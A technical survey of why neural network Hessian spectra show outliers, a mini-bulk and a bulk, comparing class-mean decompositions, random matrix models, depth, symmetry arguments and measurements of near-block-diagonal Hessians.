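When the network is confident and correct on an example from class c, its predicted probabilities p are close to the one-hot vector e_c, so the example's extended gradient for label c′ is close to v_c − v_c′, where v_k is the gradient of logit k. The example's extended gradients therefore all share the component v_c, which remains after averaging over c′, while the different v_c′ partly cancel.

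Suppose there are ten classes and the logit gradients are perpendicular to one another, each of length one. This is natural in the last layer, where each logit depends on different weights. For a given class c, the mean of the nine vectors v_c − v_c′ has squared length 1 + 1/9 ≈ 1.11. The average squared deviation from this mean is 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89, spread over eight directions, or 0.11 in each. If the directions belonging to different classes are also perpendicular, the outliers are ten times as large as the eigenvalues of the mini-bulk, or C times as large with C classes.

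Papyan proved a version of this for a last layer whose inputs come from a simple random model. Each class has a mean of squared length s, the means are perpendicular, and every coordinate has added noise of variance one. The network gives the right class probability 1 − α and divides α equally among the others. With b = 2 − αC/(C − 1), the eigenvalues of the expected matrix G are

- α/(C − 1) × (s(1 − α) + b), for C outliers
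- α/(C − 1) × (s/C + b), for a mini-bulk of C(C − 2)
- α/(C − 1) × b, for the bulk

and the rest are zero. With C = 10, α = 0.1 and s = 100, the three values are 1.02, 0.13 and 0.02. So a single softmax layer on well-separated classes already produces all three levels, without any depth. But the theorem assumes the separation between classes that a deep network has to learn, and it describes the average over unlimited data.

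### Removing one part at a time

Papyan used knockouts to test the attribution in real networks. A subtraction knockout subtracts a matrix B from a matrix A, and a projection knockout removes from A all the directions that B spans. If outliers disappear from A's spectrum after either knockout, Papyan attributes them to B.

Papyan compared G and E for VGG11 on MNIST by subtracting each from the Hessian. Subtracting G removed the outliers, but subtracting E left them in place. Most of the Hessian's bulk came from E, so G_within accounts only for the bulk of G, not for that of the whole Hessian.

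The parts of G are harder to see because, on a linear axis, the mini-bulk is too small and too close to the main bulk to stand out. The 2019 paper gave no direct evidence for the mini-bulk. In 2020 Papyan modified the Lanczos method to estimate the distribution of the logarithms of the eigenvalues. For VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10 with 136 examples per class, the estimate showed three separate groups. Subtracting G_class removed the largest eigenvalues, subtracting G_cross removed the smallest, and subtracting G_within removed the main bulk in the middle. Subtracting G_own had no clear effect.

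In this experiment the mini-bulk lay below the main bulk, whereas in Papyan's diagram of the typical spectrum and in the theorem it lies between the main bulk and the outliers. The small sample may be the reason. With 1,360 images, G has at most 1,360 × 9 = 12,240 nonzero eigenvalues, although the network has 28 million weights. The scatter between examples is then spread over relatively few directions, and each gets a large share. The levels still match the parts of G, but their order depends on the dataset and its size.

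Knockouts are limited as evidence because the decomposition holds for any grouping of the examples, even a random one, and subtracting a matrix that contains the outliers necessarily removes them. The informative result is that grouping by true class puts the outliers into a part of the decomposition with only C directions.

In the 2019 paper, Papyan trained VGG11, ResNet18 and DenseNet40 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, with 20 sample sizes and 100 learning rates for each pair of network and dataset, or 18,000 runs in all. For each sample size, Papyan kept the learning rate with the lowest test error. The top C eigenvalues of the class-mean part were close to those of G, but below them. They can't be larger, because the other parts of G have no negative eigenvalues, so adding them can't lower any eigenvalue.

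Further support comes from a layer's input features and its backpropagated errors, which are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs before the nonlinearity. In a fully connected layer, an extended gradient is the Kronecker product of the input features and the backpropagated error for label c′. The features depend on the example but not on the hypothetical label, so they should have C outliers and no mini-bulk, while the errors should have both. Papyan found this pattern in a fully connected network with eight layers and 2,048 neurons per hidden layer. The outliers of both the features and the errors were more distinct in deeper layers and often didn't separate from the bulk in early ones.

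Papyan used the same structure to explain why batch normalisation suppresses outliers, an effect Ghorbani and colleagues had observed. The class means of the features share a large common component, and batch normalisation subtracts it. This shortens the class means, so the outliers sink back into the bulk and the class means can no longer be detected from the eigenvalues, although they are still present. Papyan also expects no separation between bulk and outliers when there are more classes than features in a layer. This is relevant to language models, which usually have many more tokens in their vocabulary than dimensions in their feature vectors.

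### How the levels change during training

The mini-bulk and the main bulk moved apart with further training at a fixed sample size, and merged as the sample grew at a fixed training epoch. The larger sample may have merged them by spreading the scatter between examples over more directions, which would lower the main bulk towards the mini-bulk. But Papyan also reports that the distance between the class outliers and the main bulk hardly changed with sample size, which this explanation doesn't predict.

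The grouping also changes during training. In 2019 Papyan plotted the cross-class means of ImageNet networks with t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional points in the plane so that close neighbours stay close. The means grouped by the hypothetical label c′ in early epochs and by the true class c later. Over 350 epochs of training, the switch came around epoch 18 for ResNet50 and epoch 10 for VGG16.

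Part of this switch follows from the softmax. In terms of the logit gradients v_k, the extended gradient is Σ_k p_k v_k − v_c′. Early in training p is nearly uniform, so the first term is about the same for every class and only v_c′ distinguishes the groups. Later p is close to e_c, so the extended gradient is close to v_c − v_c′. If v_k depended only on the logit k and not on the example, these vectors would be as close to others with the same c′ as to others with the same c. Grouping by true class therefore also requires the gradient of a given logit to differ between examples of different classes.

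The number C can thus enter through either the C logits or the C groups of examples. An ordinary classifier has as many logits as groups, so counting outliers can't distinguish their effects.

### A model with clustered logit gradients

Fort and Ganguli (2019) built a model on the logits alone in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*. They measured the cosine similarity between the logit gradients of different examples in fully connected and convolutional networks, with ReLU and tanh activations, before and after training. Gradients of the same logit pointed in similar directions for examples of any class, and were slightly more aligned when the examples belonged to that logit's class. Gradients of different logits were nearly perpendicular.

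They then replaced the network with random numbers. Each logit k has a random mean gradient c_k, and each example adds its own random deviation. The logits are random too, and independent of the gradients. The model omits E. Its Hessian is a clustered part,

Σ_k,l c_k (average of A_kl) c_lᵀ

plus noise from the deviations. Random matrix theory predicts what happens to such a sum. If the eigenvalues of the clustered part are large enough relative to the noise, they appear as outliers beside a bulk, and below a threshold the bulk swallows them.

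The model's Hessian had a bulk of eigenvalues and nine (C − 1) outliers when simulated with 10 classes, 300 examples, 1,000 weights and a clustering strength set to match real networks. The top ten eigenvectors accounted for 71 per cent of the squared length of the gradient. The model has no structure in its data or architecture, so clustering by logit is enough to produce a first level of outliers.

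Fort and Ganguli add, without showing the data, that mean gradients of unequal length give C outliers. But every row of A sums to zero, so the clustered part has rank at most C − 1 whatever their lengths, and any further outlier would have to come from another source. The model can't produce a mini-bulk either. Its cross-class means are all combinations of the same C mean gradients, so they span at most C − 1 directions after the softmax removes one. A mini-bulk of up to C(C − 2) more directions requires gradients that depend on the example's class as well as on the logit, as they do in Papyan's decomposition.

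### A product form for each layer

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Dissecting Hessian*, looked at the Hessian of one layer at a time. For a single input, the Hessian of a fully connected layer is M ⊗ x xᵀ, where x is the layer's input and M is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. In the last layer, M is the softmax curvature A. Their decoupling conjecture states that one may average the two factors separately:

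average of (M ⊗ x xᵀ) ≈ (average of M) ⊗ (average of x xᵀ)

This approximation holds if M and x xᵀ are roughly independent across examples. In a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, it reproduced the top eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the layer Hessians reasonably well.

The second factor, the average of x xᵀ, is close to a rank-one matrix because ReLU outputs are never negative, which gives the average input to a layer a large norm. Across the networks tested, the squared cosine between the top eigenvector of this matrix and the average input was 0.997 on average. The rank-one part from the average input was typically about 12 times as large as the remaining variation, in operator norm. The large eigenvalues of the layer Hessian are therefore roughly those of the average M, all multiplied by the same number, and any outliers must come from M.

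For one input to a ReLU network, M has rank at most C − 1, because the layer's outputs affect the loss only through the logits and A has rank at most C − 1. Averaging over inputs could raise the rank, since different inputs switch on different neurons. Wu and colleagues proved that the rank of the average stays approximately C − 1 for the first layer of a large two-layer network with random weights and random data. In trained networks, they found a gap in the eigenvalues of the average M when the labels were real, but not when they were random. They also found the gap before training, which fits clustering by logit. Its absence after training on random labels suggests that in trained networks the pattern depends on real similarities within a class.

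The factorisation also explains an unexpected similarity between networks. Wu and colleagues trained five networks of each design from different random starts. The weights of such networks usually have almost nothing in common, but the top eigenspaces of their layer Hessians overlapped strongly. The overlap peaked when the number of eigenvectors was close to the number of outputs of the layer, for example 120 in one layer of LeNet5, a small convolutional network. These eigenvectors cover every output combined with one input direction, the average input, so the eigenspaces of two networks overlap if their average inputs point the same way. In the first layer the average inputs are identical because the data are the same, and in later layers they are similar because all their entries are non-negative. Since the position of the peak depends on the width of the layer, it isn't evidence for a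 level of C eigenvalues.

In 2020, Papyan tested the same factorisation, which optimisers use to approximate curvature under the name KFAC. In the eight-layer network, its outliers and mini-bulk did not match those of G. KFAC averages over all classes before multiplying, so it combines the feature mean of one class with the error mean of another, although no example belongs to both. Papyan's alternative computes one Kronecker product per class and then averages them. It matched G much better in deep layers, but in some shallow ones, such as the second layer on CIFAR-10, it was no better than KFAC.

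These results conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, possibly in part because Papyan's network used batch normalisation. Wu and colleagues found that the factorisation is less accurate with batch normalisation, because the average input no longer dominates. When the average input does dominate, all classes have nearly the same input direction, so averaging within classes or across them makes little difference.

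### Why the gradients cluster

A knockout is computed on a trained network, so it traces the outliers to the class means but doesn't explain why training makes these means large and separates them. The companion accounts leave similar gaps. Fort and Ganguli measure the clustering of logit gradients and then assume it in their model, and Wu and colleagues leave open why their conjecture holds and why the average M has low rank in more general networks.

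In a recent retest, Liao and Kyrillidis subtracted the overall gradient from the average ordinary gradient of each class. The resulting vectors span a space of C − 1 dimensions, because their weighted sum is zero. In a fully connected network on MNIST and a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, this space almost coincided with the span of the top nine Hessian eigenvectors throughout training. In a three-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation, the overlap was only about 0.6, where 1 means identical spaces, and there was no clear gap between the outliers and the bulk.

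So the class gradients account well for the top eigenvectors where there are distinct outliers, and much less well where there are none. Liao and Kyrillidis list as open problems why class gradients identify the top eigenvectors and why the top eigenvalues grow away from the bulk during training. One possible cause is neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to gather at their mean late in training. Garrod and Keating (2024) derive the levels from neural collapse in a simplified model in *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning*.

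## Can the same pattern arise without classes?

A network with a single numerical output has no classes, yet its Hessian can also have a few large eigenvalues far above many small ones. Some researchers therefore look for the pattern's origin in the statistics of large random matrices, the depth of the network, or symmetries of the data rather than in the class structure.

### A network with one input and one output

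Singh and Hofmann, in *Closed form of the Hessian Spectrum for some Neural Networks*, worked out every Hessian eigenvalue under the squared loss for a network that takes one number x and has m hidden neurons. Without a nonlinearity, its output is (w · v) x, where v holds the m incoming weights and w the m outgoing ones.

The gradient of this output with respect to all 2m weights is x times the vector (v, w), so it lies along the same line for every example. G therefore has a single nonzero eigenvalue, s(‖w‖² + ‖v‖²), where s is the average of x². E couples each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights with strength e, the average of x times the error. E alone has m eigenvalues at +e and m at −e, and adding G moves only one of each. With 100 neurons, the Hessian has 99 eigenvalues at +e, 99 at −e and two outlying eigenvalues. When training converges, e reaches zero, so 199 of the 200 eigenvalues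 vanish, leaving one large eigenvalue.

With ReLU, the Hessian splits into two such matrices, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. An outlier therefore requires gradients that share a direction, but not classes. Shared gradient directions also produce the outliers in Papyan's account of classifiers.

### Random matrices

Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, replaced both parts of the Hessian with random matrices. For G they used a Wishart matrix, an average of products r rᵀ in which the vectors r have independent random entries and stand in for the gradients. For E they used a Wigner matrix, a symmetric matrix whose entries are otherwise independent random numbers with mean zero. According to *Appearance of Random Matrix Theory in Deep Learning* (2021), they assumed that the data and the weights are independent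 and normally distributed, and that the two matrices combine by "free addition". This means that the eigenvectors of one are unrelated to those of the other, so the eigenvalue distributions of the two matrices determine that of their sum.

The model has two main parameters, the loss and the ratio φ of weights to training examples. The ratio determines the shape of the Wishart part, whose nonzero eigenvalues lie between (1 − √φ)² and (1 + √φ)² in standard units. With four weights per example, three quarters of the eigenvalues are zero and the rest lie between 1 and 9. So the model reproduces a large mass of eigenvalues at zero when there are many more weights than examples.

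The loss determines how much of the Wigner part enters the mixture. *Estimating the Spectral Density of Large Implicit Matrices* (2018) describes the two extremes. At a point with high loss and zero gradient, the Hessian is a pure Wigner matrix, with as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. At a global minimum, it is a pure Wishart matrix, with no negative eigenvalues. Pennington and Bahri predicted that the number of negative eigenvalues, while small, grows as the 3/2 power of the loss above the level at which they first appear. Their simulations supported this. This exponent arises because the density of eigenvalues near the edge of the distribution rises like the square root of the distance from the edge. If the edge moves a distance t below zero, the share of negative eigenvalues is therefore proportional to t^(3/2).

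The model has no outliers, because its random gradients share no direction. Adding a fixed matrix to the random one can produce them. For example, when a term of strength t along one fixed direction is added to a large Wigner matrix whose eigenvalues fill the range from −2 to 2, a single eigenvalue appears at t + 1/t if t is greater than 1. A term of strength 5 therefore gives an outlier at 5.2. If t is 1 or less, nothing separates from the bulk. The number of outliers can't exceed the number of directions added. Random matrix theory predicts where the outliers lie, but their number has to come from elsewhere, such as the clustering of logit gradients in Fort and Ganguli's model.

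*Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* (2022) later relaxed the assumptions about the bulk. It doesn't require the Hessian to be a Wigner matrix, and relies instead on more general properties of the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of random matrices. It derives results for the outliers and compares them with experiments. Relaxing the Wigner assumption was useful because it had little direct support. *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020) notes that only one earlier work had investigated E systematically. Under the squared loss, the term modelled as Wigner is also zero once a network fits its training data exactly.

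The best evidence for random matrix behaviour in real networks concerns the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues. Many random matrices share the same gap statistics even when their overall eigenvalue distributions are quite different. *Appearance of Random Matrix Theory in Deep Learning* reports that Hessians of real networks have the same gap statistics as Wigner matrices with Gaussian entries. But these statistics hold for so many kinds of matrix that we can infer little from them about where the outliers come from. Random matrix models are therefore compatible with the class-mean account. They describe the scatter that remains after subtracting the class means, but don't explain the class means.

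### Depth

In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue that depth alone can separate the eigenvalues into two groups. They study a linear network with L layers, which computes W_L ⋯ W_1 x, under the squared loss. The inputs are whitened, meaning they vary equally in all directions. The target is a linear map of rank r that treats r input directions equally and ignores the others. The layers start balanced, so they all have the same singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions). Deng and colleagues prove that the layers stay balanced under gradient descent and that E shrinks exponentially, leaving G.

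In the simplest case, all r nonzero singular values of every layer equal the same number μ, which tends to 1 during training. The Hessian then approaches a matrix with only two distinct nonzero eigenvalues:

- L μ^(2(L−1)), which occurs r² times
- μ^(2(L−1)), which occurs (d_in + d_out − 2r) r times

Here d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. The larger value is exactly L times the smaller.

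The proof considers changes to the whole network's map that send one input direction to one output direction. Layer l can make such a change only if the layers before it pass on the input direction and the layers after it can produce the output direction. If the target uses both directions, every layer can make the change, and the curvatures from all L layers add up. If the target uses only the output direction, only the first layer can make the change, because it alone receives the raw input. If the target uses only the input direction, only the last layer can, because it alone writes directly to the output. In both of these cases, the curvature comes from a single layer. If the target uses neither direction, no layer can make the change and the curvature is zero.

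The target uses both directions in r × r pairs, which gives the r² large eigenvalues. Deng and colleagues tested the count on a three-layer network with 10 inputs, 16 outputs, hidden layers of 20 neurons, 920 weights in total and a target of rank 4. As predicted, they found 16 large eigenvalues and 72 smaller ones, and the ratio between the groups was about 3. For networks with L = 2 to 7 layers, the ratio of the average large eigenvalue to the average small one stayed close to L. This was also true when they applied tanh after each layer, so the effect doesn't require an exactly linear network.

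The theorem also covers unequal singular values, as long as the largest is less than L^(1/(2(L−1))) times the smallest. This condition gets stricter in deeper networks, since the limit on the ratio falls from 1.41 for two layers to 1.18 for seven, although Deng and colleagues remark that it gets easier to satisfy. In their setting this matters less late in training, because all r singular values converge to 1.

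The title *Depth, Not Data* is right about the size of the gap, but the number of large eigenvalues depends on the data through the rank r of the target matrix. In classification with one-hot labels, this matrix is the average of y xᵀ, and its row for class c is the average input of that class multiplied by the class's share of the examples. Its rank is the number of linearly independent class means, which is at most C, or C − 1 after subtracting the overall mean from the inputs. The r directions in the theorem are therefore the directions of the class means, and whitening the inputs doesn't remove them.

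With ten classes and a target of rank 10, the theorem also predicts 100 equal large eigenvalues, more than the class-count rule does. Measurements on classifiers usually find about ten, with the mini-bulk below them. Depth can lift about C² eigenvalues above the rest, but in this model it doesn't separate C of them from the other large ones.

The L-fold gap comes entirely from the cross-layer blocks. Each layer's own block contributes only one term to the sum, and with μ = 1 all its nonzero eigenvalues equal 1. Setting the cross-layer blocks to zero would therefore remove the large group. But Wu and colleagues found outliers in the Hessians of single layers, and Papyan's theorem gives all three levels in a single softmax layer. Depth can't explain those outliers, although it could make the outliers of the full Hessian larger.

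### The largest class and the largest eigenvalue

A few months later, Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derived the eigenvalues of G for linear networks with general targets. (Jasraj Singh, the first author, is not the Singh who worked with Hofmann.) For two layers and inputs that vary equally in all directions, each eigenvalue is

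λ_ij = s (σ_i² + τ_j²)

where s is the average squared input along any direction, σ_i is a singular value of the first layer and τ_j one of the second. If the inputs vary unequally and s is the largest such average, the formula is an upper bound.

An earlier analysis concluded that the largest eigenvalue is the larger of the two squared terms rather than their sum. Jasraj Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier analysis's assumption that the Hessian is block-diagonal across layers. When they trained two-layer networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the sum predicted the largest eigenvalue increasingly well as training progressed. With equal singular values, the sum is twice the larger term, which is the depth effect for L = 2.

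For L balanced layers, the eigenvalues are

λ_ij = s (σ_i^(2(L−1)) + σ_i^(2(L−2)) σ_j² + … + σ_j^(2(L−1)))

The sum has L terms, one per layer. If σ_i = σ_j = σ, the sum is L σ^(2(L−1)), the large eigenvalue of Deng and colleagues. If σ_j is zero, only the first term remains, which gives the smaller group.

The two papers disagree about how many eigenvalues are nonzero. Jasraj Singh and colleagues give the square of the smallest layer width as the maximum, but this omits pairs of singular values in which one is zero. For a network with 784 inputs, 10 outputs and a target of rank 10, their maximum is 100, while the formula from Deng and colleagues gives 100 large eigenvalues and 7,740 smaller nonzero ones. Deng and colleagues' count is correct because the first layer can change the network's response to any of the 784 input directions.

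Class sizes enter through the labels. Suppose the network fits one-hot labels exactly. The singular values of the whole map then depend on the shares of the classes in the data, and each balanced layer takes the L-th root of them. The largest eigenvalue is

λ_max = L s^(1/L) a^(1−1/L)

where a is the share of the largest class. With four layers, s = 1 and ten equal classes, this gives 4 × 0.1^0.75 ≈ 0.71. If one class makes up half of the data, it gives 4 × 0.5^0.75 ≈ 2.38, more than three times as much. So even in a model without a softmax, the largest eigenvalue depends on the classes.

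They then dropped their assumptions one at a time. With a standard, unbalanced initialisation, the largest eigenvalue still grew with the share of the largest class. With tanh activations and unbalanced layers, the values differed slightly from the theory but followed the same trend. With raw instead of whitened inputs, the theory no longer held, and the largest eigenvalue did not vary consistently with the share of the largest class.

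Raw inputs also weaken the depth effect. For balanced layers, Jasraj Singh and colleagues prove that the largest eigenvalue lies between a lower bound and L times that bound. For the least-squares solution, it was near the upper limit on whitened data but near the lower one on the original datasets. This suggests that the L-fold amplification in *Depth, Not Data* depends on whitening, and ordinary training data aren't whitened. However, the result covers only the largest eigenvalue, not the gap below it.

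### Symmetry between classes

*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: The Origin of Symmetry and Its Breaking* (Arjevani, 2026) addresses the experimental results of Sagun and colleagues, which random matrix theory doesn't explain well. Random matrix results usually describe very large matrices, but the pattern already appears in networks with 18 weights. Arjevani proposes that the Hessian is close to a more symmetric matrix with many repeated eigenvalues, and that small departures from symmetry split the repeated eigenvalues into clusters.

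A 3 × 3 matrix with 3 in each diagonal entry and −1 everywhere else shows the mechanism. Reordering the three coordinates leaves it unchanged. Its eigenvalues are 1, for the vector (1, 1, 1), and 4, which occurs twice, for all vectors whose entries sum to zero. Changing the diagonal to 3.2, 3 and 2.8 breaks the symmetry, and the eigenvalues become about 0.99, 3.89 and 4.12. The repeated eigenvalue has split into two, both still far from the third.

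Arjevani's main classification example has 15 classes, each a round Gaussian cloud centred at a random point on a sphere in 15 dimensions. The network has two hidden layers of 30 ReLU neurons and no biases, which makes 1,800 weights. Arjevani writes down weights that give the best possible predictions for these overlapping clouds, rather than training the network.

The next step moves the 15 centres to the nearest set of perpendicular centres of equal length. The classes are now interchangeable, because a reflection of the input space can swap any two centres without changing the other centres or the round shape of the clouds. The curvature along a small change to the weights therefore stays the same if the classes are reordered and the change is rearranged to match.

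This restricts the eigenvalues, because reordering the classes turns an eigenvector into another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. If an eigenvector assigns one number to each class, the 15 numbers are either all equal, which gives one direction, or sum to zero, which gives 14 directions. Reordering any one of these 14 directions produces vectors that span all 14, so they must share one eigenvalue. Eigenvectors that assign a number to each pair of classes come in larger sets, some with 90 or 91 directions. Arjevani shows that most of these directions have little effect on the network's predictions, so their eigenvalues are small. At the symmetric reference, only 2C − 1 = 29 eigenvalues stay clearly away from zero.

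Returning the centres to their original positions breaks the symmetry. The 14-fold eigenvalue splits into 14 separate eigenvalues, which are the C − 1 outliers. The large cluster near zero remains.

One weakness is that the reference is far from the original. Fifteen random unit vectors in 15 dimensions are usually far from perpendicular as a group. The singular values of the matrix they form range from near 0 to almost 2, while those of perpendicular unit vectors all equal 1. Under general bounds on how far eigenvalues can move, the 14-fold eigenvalue could therefore split into widely scattered values. In Arjevani's computed spectrum, the 14 outliers remain separate from the rest, but symmetry alone doesn't guarantee this.

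With two classes, a similar argument explains the two outliers that Sagun and colleagues found. Their data has centres at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so swapping the two input coordinates leaves it unchanged. In the solutions that Arjevani's training reached, each first-layer neuron gives the two inputs equal weight. If we swap the two columns of a small change to these weights and also swap the input coordinates, the effect on the output is the same. The change and its swapped version therefore have equal curvature, averaged over the data. The familiar symmetries that reorder or rescale a network's neurons don't imply this equality.

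This and similar symmetries force the nonzero Hessian eigenvalues to occur in pairs when the network has no final-layer bias. Adding the bias splits the leading pair into two outliers. In the smallest network, which has 18 weights, 12 of the 18 eigenvalues are zero.

Real classes are not interchangeable, since cats resemble dogs more than trucks. Arjevani tested the idea on a three-layer network trained on MNIST with the squared loss, looking only at the last one or two layers. The class means of the hidden features were regular enough that a linear map could approximately exchange the digits. The eigenvalues formed narrow bands when Arjevani measured distances between weights in a way that respects this exchange, and broader clusters when he used ordinary distances.

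The choice of distance matters because rescaling the weights changes the eigenvalues. For the loss ½(100a² + b²), measuring a in units a tenth as large changes the eigenvalues from 100 and 1 to 1 and 1. For the last two layers, Arjevani also fitted a change of coordinates to make the symmetry more accurate. The MNIST result therefore shows an approximate symmetry in a trained classifier, but it is weaker evidence for the symmetry account than the Gaussian examples.

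In classification, the symmetry account extends the class-mean account. If the classes are interchangeable, the class means in Papyan's G_class all have the same length and the same angle to one another. G_class then has one eigenvalue for the overall average and another, repeated C − 1 times, for the differences between classes. Arjevani's symmetry argument gives the same directions, and it adds a reason for the C − 1 outliers to have similar sizes. The symmetry is also closely connected to neural collapse. Arjevani shows this in an unconstrained feature model, a simplified model that treats the features entering the last layers as free variables to optimise. There, the full symmetry between classes holds under ordinary distances exactly when the features have collapsed to evenly spread class means of equal length.

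### Outliers in regression

Arjevani's main evidence against attributing the outliers to classes comes from regression. The inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers, and the target is the sum of their positive parts, ReLU(x_1) + … + ReLU(x_d). The network has three layers. Under the squared loss, the number of outliers grows in proportion to d, even though the network always has one output.

For d = 10 and ten neurons per hidden layer, the network has 231 weights. At the global minima that Arjevani analyses, the eigenvalues fall into these groups:

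| Size of group | Number of such groups | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 120, all zero | 1 | 120 |
| 36 | 1 | 36 |
| 35 | 1 | 35 |
| 9 | 4 | 36 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |

The nonzero eigenvalues form exact groups only for distances that respect the symmetry, but the number of zero eigenvalues doesn't depend on the distance. The groups of 9 arise for the same reason as the group of 14 in the classification example. The ten inputs are interchangeable, so the directions that assign one number to each input split into one direction with equal numbers and nine independent directions whose numbers sum to zero.

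The linear-network formula also implies that a one-output network can have many nonzero eigenvalues if its inputs vary in many directions. With a target of rank 1, the formula gives one large eigenvalue and d − 1 smaller nonzero ones, even without a nonlinearity.

Levels can also arise without classes. Arjevani analysed a simplified AlexNet (an early image network) with one channel per convolutional layer, trained on the same kind of regression task with d × d images. In suitable coordinates, the nonzero eigenvalues of its Hessian include one of order d⁴, eight of order d² and d² − 1 that don't grow with d. The first layer's 3 × 3 filter has nine weights. One combination of them contributes to the largest eigenvalue, and the other eight independent combinations form the middle level.

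These results disprove the general claim that the number of outliers equals the number of outputs, but class means may still explain the outliers in classifiers. Papyan's decomposition needs class labels, which a regression task doesn't have. In Arjevani's regression task, the d interchangeable inputs correspond to the C interchangeable classes, so the number of outliers depends on how many similar items the problem contains, whether inputs or classes. Ordinary image data have distinct classes but no interchangeable pixels, which may be why the measured number of outliers is so often C.

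### A large bulk with unlimited data

Arjevani's other objection concerns the zero eigenvalues. Sagun and colleagues had explained many of them by counting examples. In a network with one output, each example adds at most one to the rank of G, so a network with 1,000 weights and 100 examples has at least 900 zero eigenvalues in G. This argument explains none of the zeros when examples outnumber weights, yet a large bulk of them remains even for the expected loss, which corresponds to unlimited data. In the regression network above, 120 of 231 eigenvalues are exactly zero with unlimited data.

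These zeros come from redundancy in the weights. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction. In Arjevani's examples, such rescalings usually account for a small share of the zeros, and most come from other weight changes that keep the output fixed. With cross-entropy, adding the same vector to the weights of every class shifts all logits equally and leaves the loss unchanged, so a last layer with 512 features contributes at least 512 zero eigenvalues, whatever the data.

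In one region of weight space, the ReLU regression network has at least d(d − 1) zero eigenvalues, even at points that are not minima, where E can be large. These zeros disappear with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

This objection applies more to the argument from the number of examples than to Papyan's account, which attributes the bulk to the scatter of individual gradients and to E. It still limits what one can conclude from a bulk near zero, which can arise from too few examples, redundant weights, or gradients that scatter weakly over many directions.

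Arjevani also points out that measured Hessians of ReLU networks can miss curvature. For example, the second derivative of ReLU(x − w) with respect to w is zero except at the kink, x = w, so automatic differentiation returns zero, and averaging over any number of samples still gives zero. But if x is a standard Gaussian, the average of the function over x is smooth in w, and its second derivative at w = 0 is about 0.40. The missing curvature comes from examples exactly at the kink, which a finite sample almost never contains.

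A measured ReLU Hessian can therefore differ from the Hessian of the expected loss, however many examples one uses. The two agree at the global minima in the regression example, because the network reproduces the target exactly there and the error that multiplies the missing term is zero. Elsewhere, for example early in training, a spectrum computed by automatic differentiation may omit part of the curvature that a theory of the expected loss predicts.

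## Where has a near-block-diagonal Hessian been measured?

Researchers have seen near-block-diagonal Hessians in networks with one hidden layer, in softmax regression and in parts of language models. Most judged this from pictures of the matrix. Dong and colleagues also measured block ratios, but only in networks with random weights.

A Hessian's block structure depends on the choice of weight axes but its eigenvalues don't, so block structure has to be measured from the matrix entries. "Near-block-diagonal" can mean that the blocks between classes, between neurons, or between layers are small, and these claims are independent. With the squared loss, for example, the blocks between classes are exactly zero in every network, but the blocks between hidden neurons can still be large.

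### Blocks between neurons

Collobert (2004) made the first of these measurements in a doctoral thesis, *Large Scale Machine Learning*, while investigating why networks trained with the squared loss did worse than networks trained with cross-entropy. On Forest, a two-class dataset, networks with 500 hidden neurons misclassified 11.6 per cent of their training examples with the squared loss and 4.4 per cent with cross-entropy.

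Collobert examined the Hessian of a smaller network with 10 hidden neurons and one output, using 10,000 training examples. A 10 × 10 grid shows the operator norm of each neuron block by colour. With cross-entropy, the diagonal cells stood out clearly after one training iteration. With the squared loss, many off-diagonal cells were also large after ten iterations. Collobert argued that a block-diagonal Hessian makes training easier because the best change to one neuron's weights then hardly depends on the others.

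The two pictures come from different stages of training, so they don't isolate the effect of the loss. Their colour scales are also linear, which makes it hard to tell a block a tenth as large as the biggest from one a hundredth as large. Collobert found a block-diagonal Hessian with the squared loss too, in a mixture of five experts, where the experts are small networks and a further network decides how much each one contributes. Each block there pairs all the weights of two experts, so the division is much coarser than one by neuron.

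Dong and colleagues made similar pictures for their CIFAR-100 network, which has 8 hidden neurons and 100 classes. They computed its Hessian on 128 images at random initialisation and plotted the absolute value of every entry. With both losses they saw 108 blocks along the diagonal, one for each neuron and one for each class. The 8 neuron blocks conflict with Collobert's result because they appear with the squared loss too.

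A second experiment followed the blocks through training. The data were 5,000 inputs of 500 independent Gaussian numbers each, with labels chosen at random from 500 classes. The network again had 8 hidden neurons and was trained until the loss converged. The neuron blocks stayed visible throughout, with both losses. But with random labels the network can only learn the individual examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether neurons become more strongly coupled when they learn features that many examples share.

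Dong and colleagues measured block ratios in randomly initialised networks with cross-entropy loss, 300 inputs and 300 examples. For each number of classes C, they drew 200 networks and divided the squared Frobenius norm of an off-diagonal neuron block by that of a diagonal one. The ratio fell towards zero as C grew, at the rate their theory predicts.

With two classes, Dong and colleagues saw no block structure at initialisation for either loss, whatever the number of clusters in the inputs. With 500 classes, the blocks appeared for every number of clusters. Collobert's cross-entropy picture, however, shows clear blocks with only two classes. Dong and colleagues accept that result but don't explain it. One difference is that Collobert's network had already begun to learn, while Dong's had random weights.

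Dong and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues found neuron blocks in small transformer language models in 2024, and that Malinovskii and colleagues found a similar structure in OPT-125M, which has 125 million weights. Zhang and colleagues' pictures cover the attention layers, the fully connected layers and the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors.

Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, studied GPT-2, a language model of about the same size. The complete Hessian would have more than 10¹⁶ entries, so they estimated single rows. A row contains the second derivatives that pair one weight with every other weight in the network. The entries were largest for weights of the same neuron, smaller for weights of other neurons in the same layer, and smallest for weights in other layers. According to slides from a 2025 talk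 on the work of Dong and colleagues, the diagonal blocks in sampled parts of this Hessian were more than 10,000 times as large as the off-diagonal ones.

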